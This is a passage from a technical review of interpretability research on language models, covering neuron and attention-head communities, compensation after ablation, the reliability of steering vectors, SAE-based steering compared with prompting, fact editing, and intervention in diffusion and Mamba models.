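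The algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one module, so the lack of overlap is an assumption rather than a finding. Yu and colleagues also judged the modules by their activity, which doesn't show what the model would lose without them.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for neuron groups without predefining tasks, then tested the groups by ablation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. At the end of each prompt, they used attribution patching to estimate how much setting each MLP neuron to zero would change the log probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated changes, ignoring sign, and counted how often each pair of neurons appeared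 together across prompts.

Common neurons often appear together by chance, so Shilov and colleagues compared each pair's count of shared prompts with the count predicted from the two neurons' individual frequencies. If each of two neurons appears in 1% of ten million prompts, they should coincide in about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 is more than nine standard deviations too high. The researchers connected pairs that exceeded eight standard deviations and divided the resulting graph into communities with the standard Leiden algorithm, at six levels of detail. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

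They tested the communities on ten million new prompts. Let $C$ be a community and $S$ some or all of the layers it occupies. They measured how far three ablations moved the next-token probabilities from their original values $p_x$, using the KL divergence:

$$D(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-C_S}) \ge 0.7, \qquad D(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-S}) \ge 0.7, \qquad D(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{C \mid S}) \le 0.2 .$$

The first ablation zeroes the community's neurons in $S$ to test whether they are necessary. The second zeroes every MLP neuron in those layers except the always-on ones. The third keeps only the community and the always-on neurons, to test whether they are sufficient. Without the second condition, if the layers hardly mattered for the prompt, any group would pass the sufficiency test.

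### Six neurons for "an"

One community, made up of six neurons in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. Without the community, its top prediction is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an".

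| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the community and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, so the model can lose nearly all of them on these prompts as long as it keeps these ten. Removing only the six selected neurons did more damage than removing them along with almost all the neurons around them. The neighbouring neurons may make words that begin with consonants more likely, which would matter only when the six are not there to outweigh them.

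The group is sufficient only for the MLP contribution of its own six layers. The attention heads and the other 26 MLP layers were still running, and the model's choice of "essential" over other words that begin with a vowel depended on them.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer. The share was 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers and 3.3% when it had to explain twelve. In a smaller comparison, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and communities with shuffled members still covered about 3%, so some of the coverage doesn't depend on finding neurons that belong together. Shuffled communities may cover a prompt when they happen to contain one strong neuron that can explain a layer's contribution alone.

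The other 90% of predictions may also have modules that the method missed. It looks only at the last token, and at each level of fineness it puts every neuron in only one community, so it would miss groups that share neurons or work across several tokens.

Most of the communities concern the choice of a particular word. A language model classified the communities found at one level of granularity by function. It labelled 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other", 20% as suppressing a particular token, and only 4% as involving retrieval or computation. Grammar accounted for 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts they explained.

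The tests also largely fail to measure collateral damage. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed, 99.7% ended in "an", which suggests a specific function. But a prompt counts only if the community is both necessary and sufficient for it. If removing the six neurons also ruined the model's predictions on a different kind of prompt, one that depends on many other neurons in those layers, that prompt would fail the sufficiency test and not be counted. A double dissociation would require measuring the damage on all other prompts.

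### A community of attention heads

Attention heads can also form groups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* finds them from the weights alone, by measuring how well the directions that one component writes to the residual stream match those that a later component reads. If $W$ is the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's, the coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

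where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

One of GPT-2 Small's five communities contains 30 of its 144 heads, including all five known induction heads. An induction head helps a model copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. The study gave the model sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured copying by how much better the model predicted the repeat than the original. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and fixing random groups with as many heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9%.

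This is strong evidence that a group defined by wiring can also be a good target for ablation. Hod and colleagues found this only inconsistently in image classifiers. But the study tested only the community whose function was already known, so the other four may be less useful targets.

The same study also shows that a large effect can come with poor specificity. It used the couplings to choose two directions in the residual stream and deleted them throughout the network. In six models this removed between 82 and 96% of the copying advantage. But in some models the deletion damaged much more than copying. The average loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 Small, which means the model gave the correct next token about a fifth of its former probability (as a geometric average), and by 9.7 nats in one of the Pythia models.

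### Why removing one component often does little

Ablating a component can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged because other components compensate. Researchers noticed this in GPT-2 Small when they disabled the attention heads that normally supply a name and certain other heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

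The residual stream makes the effect easy to see, because the final vector is a sum. With $a^l$ and $m^l$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$, $z^0$ for the initial vector and $w_i$ for the direction that the model uses to score token $i$,

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big( z^0 + \sum_l (a^l + m^l) \Big) \cdot w_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the whole sum, by which the model normalises it. A layer's direct effect is its own term in this sum. Its total effect is the change in the score when one ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they use.

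On factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually reduced the right answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less after the ablation.

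| Contribution to the right answer's score (invented data) | Intact | Layer 18 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | +4 | 0 |
| Attention layer 20 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Late MLP layers | −2 | −1 |
| Everything else | +3 | +3 |
| Total | 6 | 4.5 |

The direct effect of layer 18 is 4, but its total effect is only 1.5. The compensation was also partial in the real model. McGrath and colleagues were surprised to find any compensation, because they had trained the model without dropout, so it had never run with components missing during training.

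Normalisation can add a third kind of repair. If removing a component makes the sum smaller, the model divides by a smaller $\sigma$, which enlarges every remaining contribution. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures all three kinds. After the study ablated ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL, repair restored 0.97 points of the score, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more. With twenty or more heads removed, this backup was at least twice as large as the repair from weaker suppression. Repair also occurred when the study stored some heads' weights at low precision instead of removing them, so it is not just an artefact of setting activations to zero.

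Backup components are hard to find by removing one component at a time, because they do little while the main ones work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When it ranked heads by the damage from removing each alone, a random backup head outranked a random non-backup head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 94% when it removed the three main heads first and ranked the rest by how much their importance grew.

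### Backup or counterweight?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that backup components were already responding to the main component before it was ablated, and that the ablation only reveals this. The term "backup" suggests instead that these components switch on when the main one fails. A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts, so Ahmad et al. varied the main component's signal gradually.

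They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons with a large influence on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$), through a midpoint with no information about truth ($\lambda = 0$), to the values for the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found roughly a straight line:

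$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = -0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The component lowers the right verdict's score by 2 in the intact model but by only 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$, so removing the main signal appears to trigger a repair of 1.5. At $\lambda = -1$ the component raises the score. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat at first as $\lambda$ fell, then rise.

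Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights and the other 16, which pass on the main signal, relays. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a median error of about 9% of each component's range. Components whose input weights matched the main neuron's output tended to have steeper slopes, so one can partly predict from the weights which components will compensate.

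These results are good evidence for a gradual response, but they do not rule out backup in the ordinary sense. A component that contributes +0.5 normally and +1.5 after the main signal disappears also has a negative slope, so it counts as a counterweight here even though it supported the right answer in both cases. The experiment also disturbed only one or two neurons. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found backup dominant after removing many whole heads, which is compatible with a gradual response to a small disturbance.

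The main neurons look like a small module. Replacing their values with those for the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the score gap between the right and wrong verdicts. However, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, this replacement pushes towards the wrong answer. If the gap also changes linearly with these values, only removing the neurons' information would reduce the gap by about half as much.

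### Redundancy inside a group

The model can lose any one of the six "an" neurons with little effect simply because their effects overlap. Shilov and colleagues tested every possible subset of the six after removing all other MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones. With all six intact, the average KL divergence was 0.06, and removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only the strongest neuron, in layer 14, gave 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were missing. Two others, in layers 5 and 12, together reached about 0.2 without it. Removing all three raised the divergence to 2.20.

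Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Suppose that words beginning with a consonant would otherwise lead by 4 points, and each of the six neurons adds 2 points to words beginning with a vowel. With all six neurons, vowels lead by 8 points and have a probability of 99.97%. Without one neuron, they lead by 6 and the probability is still 99.8%. Without four, it falls to 50%. When one neuron is removed, the others don't have to change their output, because together they still add more than the 4 points needed.

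A behaviour can survive an ablation because the group had a surplus or because components outside it compensated by changing their outputs. Recording the remaining components before and after the ablation can distinguish the two. If the behaviour survives and their outputs stay the same, there was a surplus, whereas if their outputs change in a way that restores the score, there was compensation. Both can happen at once, since an early neuron may also feed a later one in the same group.

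Redundancy within a neuron group and compensation from outside it call for different edits. Removing the whole group defeats redundancy within it, while a test that removes one neuron at a time would wrongly dismiss every member of the "an" group as unimportant. Components outside the group may still compensate after it is removed, so the experimenter has to search the damaged model again to find them, unless training has discouraged such backup from forming.

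Five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of copying, and the full attention-head community accounted for 94.7%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes the difference to redundancy in the community's other 25 heads. Those heads may contribute to copying all the time or only after the induction heads fail, and some may supply information that later heads need.

Not every group is redundant. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

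### Are transformer neurons too mixed to be modular?

Other researchers have found single units in transformers too mixed to make good modules. Saha and colleagues, for example, needed a rotation to separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons and attention heads often do not correspond to single computations. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into many simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing another. They trained these pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. In the attention layers, pieces with a recognisable role typically spanned several heads.

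These findings are compatible with the neuron groups, partly because they concern different functions. Every sentence has both syntax and meaning, so a neuron active on a sentence can easily carry information about both, whereas few prompts require both long division and a judgement about someone's feelings. A result for one pair of functions is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on how finely one divides the functions. One community in Llama-3.1-8B supports multiplication, division and kilometre-to-mile conversion. It is mixed if the aim is to disable only division, but it could still be specific to formal reasoning. Shilov and colleagues' "an" group is much narrower than any of Han and colleagues' domains. Neither study tested whether one can remove a single arithmetic operation without removing the others.

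The tests also cover different neurons. Han and colleagues' clearest results are for the top 0.1% of neurons. With the top 5%, the overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across them, so most of the neurons a task uses may well be mixed. A mostly mixed network can still contain a small specialised core. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, which were specific to their task but varied between examples, are consistent with this.

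All the neuron groups described here consist of MLP neurons, whose activation function favours individual axes. These results give no reason to expect similar groups among the coordinates of the residual stream, or a similar division of functions among attention heads. None of these studies ran the same test on a recurrent or convolutional network, so they can't show whether transformers are unusually modular.

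For a broad ability such as arithmetic, a small group of MLP neurons is a reasonable first target, as long as one checks whether other components still produce the ability. If they do, enlarging the group will remove more of the ability but also damage others. For properties that occur together in every sentence, a learned direction or one of Bushnaq and colleagues' weight pieces is probably a better target. Bushnaq and colleagues used such pieces to rewrite by hand part of how their model predicts emotions, though that model has only 67 million parameters.

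## How reliably steering and editing work in language transformers

A property such as honesty or tone has no obvious group of neurons of its own, so researchers usually try to control it with a steering vector. The standard way to build one is contrastive activation addition. Researchers take questions $x_i$, each with an answer $y_i^+$ that shows the desired behaviour and an answer $y_i^-$ that shows the opposite, and record the residual stream $a$ at the answer token in one layer. The vector is the average difference:

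$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-).$$

They then steer by adding $\lambda s$ to the residual stream, where $\lambda$ is the strength.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors worked on average, but their effect varied greatly from question to question. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports that steering often had the opposite of the desired effect with each of the seven prompt formats used to produce the training activations.

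A linear approximation shows how this can happen. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the desired answer's score on input $x$. Steering changes that score by about $\lambda\, g(x) \cdot s$, where $g(x)$ varies between inputs but $s$ is fixed. Suppose two questions have differences (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which average to $s$ = (0.6, 0). If $g$ on the second question is (−0.3, −0.8) and $\lambda = 1$, adding that question's own difference would raise the score by about 0.46, but adding the average would lower it by about 0.18.

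### Predicting success from the training activations

If the differences $\Delta_i$ mostly point the same way, their average should work for most inputs. Braun measured this agreement as the mean cosine similarity between the differences and $s$. Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement and backfired on fewer of their questions.

A second predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate along $s$. Braun projected them onto the line through their two means and computed

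$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each projected set. With means of 1 and −1 and normally distributed values, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives $d' = 4$ and puts about 2% of each set on the wrong side of the midpoint. A standard deviation of 2 gives $d' = 1$ and puts 31% there. Higher $d'$ also went with larger effects and fewer failures.

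Better training data seems unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour that scores badly on these measures. For most datasets, a steering vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. Vectors from the seven prompt formats pointed in noticeably different directions, but they performed about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same datasets.

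Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. Another possibility is that a good direction exists but is not the average difference. Linear classifiers separated the activations almost completely, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence for a better direction, because Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, whatever their labels.

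Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating $\lambda$ to the average score of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

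$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

which divides the squared distance between the two means by the total variance within the two sets.

They also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour, and checked how well each measure tracked the similarity between $s$ and that direction. In the table, manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two sets, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

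| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Agreement of differences with $s$ | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

In the artificial data, the SNR was almost unrelated to the largest overlap between feature directions. Superposition by itself may therefore matter less to steering than whether the contrast pairs isolate the right direction. The correlations for real models could partly reflect the length of $s$, though, because a longer $s$ raises the SNR and also makes each unit of $\lambda$ a larger edit, which steepens the slope. Fixing the length of the edit would remove this effect. The slope is also an average, so unlike Braun's count of failures, it can hide inputs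 on which steering backfires.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

The best strength also depends on the prompt. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million responses. They took steering directions from average differences and linear probes, and tested each at many strengths. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, expressed it coherently, or was incoherent.

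Averaged over all steering strengths, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Matters of form that are easy for a person to define, such as using emojis or capital letters, were harder to steer than the tendency to ask a clarifying question or give a warning.

To predict the outcome of steering early, Fan and colleagues generated a few tokens with steering, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. Any difference between the hidden states must come from steering, because the text is identical. They gave a classifier the size and direction of these differences at several layers and tokens. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.72 for average-difference vectors on unseen concepts.

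The classifier found 87 to 93% of the incoherent responses but mistook 20 to 37% of the successes for responses without the concept. The first two tokens supplied over three quarters of the information it used, and the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Fan and colleagues tested the most promising strengths first, up to 20 per prompt, and achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens. The classifier reduces the computation needed to find a working strength where one exists, but it does not make a poor vector more reliable.

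### Thirty-six models from fourteen families

Methods that work in the models used to develop them may fail in others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of vector in up to 36 transformers with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used each vector to try to make a model perform one of 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most when the prompt contains examples, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is the whole hidden state from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the hidden state in a run without them.

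The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy obtained with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

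Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues took each method's best score over the settings they tried. They also tested DoLa, which is meant to improve factual accuracy by comparing the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. It clearly helped Llama 1, the model family DoLa's developers had used, and partly helped Pythia, but did little or nothing for most others.

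Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking steerability to the number of layers and heads, the type of attention, the activation function or several other architectural properties. Architecture may still matter, because the models also differed in training data and optimisation, which could hide its effect. Training after the initial text-prediction stage tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse, so steerability depends on the method as well as the model.

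### Sparse autoencoders against prompting

An SAE offers thousands of directions, so in principle an experimenter can look up a feature instead of collecting contrast pairs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

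They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, using AUROC. This is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce text that expresses it.

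| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, as it did in Bhalla and colleagues' smaller comparison. SAEs did poorly, perhaps partly because their labels came from an automatic system that, according to Wu and colleagues, tends to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

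In a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled the features differently, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran Gemma-2-9B on the posts, matched each SAE feature with the tags of the posts on which it was often active, and kept up to 50 of the best feature–tag pairs per forum. With these labels, SAE steering scored about as well on several forums as AxBench's LoRA baseline. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, compared with 1.07 for prompting. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags and remained better overall, although the gap nearly closed when they counted only expression of the concept.

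Differences in how steering strength was chosen are unlikely to explain the improvement. In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen state that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, much as Jørgensen and Hansen did for each feature. The choice of concepts probably matters more. AxBench sampled its concepts from the automatic labels of existing SAE features, while the reply kept only the feature–tag pairs that matched best. Even with their original automatic labels, the features selected for the reply steered better than randomly chosen ones. The reply shows that some SAE features control their topics well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will contain such a feature for any topic a developer needs to control.

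### Why detecting a concept does not predict steering it

In AxBench, choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than SAEs.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a variable is often a bad one for changing it. Suppose a layer's activations are $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated. The reading direction (1, −1) recovers $c$ exactly because $n$ cancels out, but adding it to the activations raises $c$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises $c$ by 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged, although (1, 0) is a noisy detector of $c$. A probe learns the reading direction. An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions for this reason, and both studies steered with the decoder.

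This explains the probes better than the SAEs. An SAE feature may also respond to a concept in the input without later layers using it to write about that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore discarded features with a low output score, an estimate of how well a feature can steer. But leaving out this filter made only a modest difference, so how well a feature's activation matches a concept can sometimes predict steering. They also measured this match differently from AxBench, using how often a feature was active within a text rather than its highest activation, and heavily penalising features that were active on posts without the tag.

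### Side effects of steering

AxBench measured side effects only through fluency and instruction following. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models with a much wider set of tests, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It averaged the losses on 11 measures and plotted the average against concept expression at each strength. No activation steering method expressed the concept more than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Methods that trained their edits generally did better than those that took a direction straight from activations.

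Each method was also trained on English examples and tested on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows score changes for Gemma-2-2B on 0-to-2 scales. A-PSR applies a trained direction in every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in concept: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
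| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

These methods' intended effect carried over well to new languages, but their side effects grew. With the average-difference method, the loss of relevance more than doubled. Testing only whether the desired behaviour survives a change of context would miss this. Prompting also forced unrelated concepts into answers, which might be expected to make the answers less relevant, but the loss was much smaller.

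The overall comparison depends on giving all 11 measures equal weight. A developer worried about misuse might care far more about jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that these can become easier even when the model still seems to refuse plain requests. Some weak edits also improved unrelated scores, and reversing the direction removed the improvement or made the scores worse. These side effects therefore seem to come partly from related concepts sharing directions, not just from general disruption.

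AxBench, the reply and this suite all used Gemma-2, so the ranking may not hold for other model families. Prompting also benefits from the models' training to follow instructions, and its success is weak evidence of how modular their features are. But for practical edits, prompting is the baseline that other methods should beat, unless the edit must still work when users try to override the prompt.

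### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Changing a model's weights could make an edit permanent. A common approach locates a fact with causal tracing, which restores activations in a corrupted run, and then edits the MLP weights in the layer where restoring them had the most effect. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit, and that edits to other layers could change the fact as well or better.

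A successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. For example, suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 5 points as the capital of France, and 4 of those points come from layer 6. An edit to layer 15 that adds 8 points to "Rome" changes the answer, even though layer 15 never stored the fact and layer 6 still contributes its 4 points to "Paris".

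The example also suggests how such an edit can fail. A simple weight edit acts in proportion to the input's overlap with one direction, so if a rephrased question overlaps only half as much, the edit adds 4 points instead of 8, and "Paris" still scores 1 point higher. Later studies cited by Da Silva and colleagues found that edits were often inconsistent across contexts and could conflict with or distort other knowledge. Location probably matters more for deleting dangerous knowledge than for replacing one answer with another, because an override leaves the original in place.

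Function vectors rely on finding a small number of attention heads that carry a task, which are chosen by ranking heads by their causal effect. A small number often worked for translation into English. But in a Mistral model with 1,024 heads, the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. So the top few components may not be enough for an effective edit, even when causal tests rank them correctly.

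### Editing a diffusion language model

All the models so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over many denoising steps, using context from both sides. Its layers are still transformer layers, so the main differences are the training objective, the direction of attention and the way it generates text. They give the experimenter a choice of when and where to intervene. If $h_{k,i}$ is the residual stream at step $k$ and position $i$, the edit is

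$$h_{k,i} \leftarrow h_{k,i} + \alpha\, b_{k,i}\, v,$$

where $v$ is a feature's direction, $\alpha$ the strength, and $b_{k,i}$ is one where the experimenter intervenes and zero elsewhere.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on comparable left-to-right models. They steered the diffusion models at all 30 denoising steps, at every position in Dream but only at still-masked positions in LLaDA. The table compares Dream, using an SAE trained on its masked positions, with Qwen2.5-7B. A rise in perplexity means the text became less predictable, which usually indicates worse fluency.

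| Layer | Concept gain: Qwen | Dream | Rise in perplexity: Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 39% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 35% | 12% |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 26% | 37% |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 43% | 35% |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 19% | −1% |

Up to layer 14, the gains were about the same in both models, though the early edits harmed Dream's text much less. Dream was clearly better at expressing the concept only in the deepest layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering during diffusion is often more effective. This may be true, but they matched the range of $\alpha$, but not the total size of the intervention, and Dream received the edit at every position 30 times. The features also came from different SAEs.

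SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost equally well in its instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27, the deepest and most steerable layer. Edits at that layer may therefore need a new SAE if the model is trained further.

### When to intervene during denoising

Steering at every denoising step is wasteful if a property settles early. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked SAE features for topic, sentiment and style in four diffusion models. In the 124-million-parameter MDLM, topic features reached half their growth within the first 2% of denoising, while sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of denoising, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to Dream having started as a left-to-right model.

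They therefore divided denoising into blocks and steered each block in proportion to how much the relevant features normally grow in it. A simple model shows why this should help. Let an edit of strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ shift the property by $s_t\alpha_t$ and harm the text by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. For a given total shift, the harm is smallest when $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $s_t/c_t$. Compared with constant steering, the best schedule achieves a shift $\rho$ times as large for the same harm, where

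$$\rho^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_t s_t^2/c_t\big)\big(\sum_t c_t\big)}{\big(\sum_t s_t\big)^2}.$$

In MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features falls in the first of eight blocks. If the remaining 29% is spread evenly over the other seven, sensitivity to steering follows the same pattern, and steering does equal harm in every block, then $\rho^2 \approx 4.1$. The best schedule would then double the shift for the same harm, or achieve the same shift with about a quarter of the harm. This schedule would have no advantage if the growth were even across all blocks.

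In seven steering tasks across the four models, the adaptive schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering did. But a feature's growth only indirectly indicates how sensitive the model is to an edit. For example, a model might respond most strongly to an edit made just before the feature grows. Steering one block at a time and measuring the result would test this directly.

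Among the four models, the training loss seems to have affected the SAE features more than the architecture did, but this comparison is rough because it uses only two pairs of models, and feature similarity was low in both. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different training losses, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. MDLM and Dream have different architectures and differ in size by a factor of 56, but their training losses are from the same family, and their similarity was 0.23.

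## Recurrent and state-space models: two places to intervene

The small recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues ablated have one obvious place to edit, the recurrent state. Mamba has both a recurrent state and a residual stream. If it infers "Seattle" from "the Space Needle", it can hold "Seattle" in the residual vector for the current token, where later blocks can use it. But Mamba has no attention, so it cannot retrieve that vector when processing later tokens. Information reaches those tokens only through the state, apart from a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. A concept that matters both now and later may therefore be in both the residual stream and the state.

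An edit to the state persists for the same reason. In Mamba, each coordinate of the state has a negative constant $a$, and each token has a step size $\Delta$ that the block computes from the input. If an experimenter adds $\delta$ to a coordinate after token $t$, the amount left after $k$ more tokens is

$$\delta\, e^{a(\Delta_{t+1} + \dots + \Delta_{t+k})} .$$

With $a = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, 37% of the edit remains after 50 tokens and 2% after 200. With $\Delta = 0.1$, less than 1% remains after 50. How long an edit lasts therefore depends on the text that follows it. An edit to a transformer's residual stream can also affect later tokens, because they can attend to what it changed. But a transformer keeps a separate record for each token, while Mamba adds everything into one state of fixed size, where the edit mixes with the state's other contents.

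### Steering Mamba and a matched transformer

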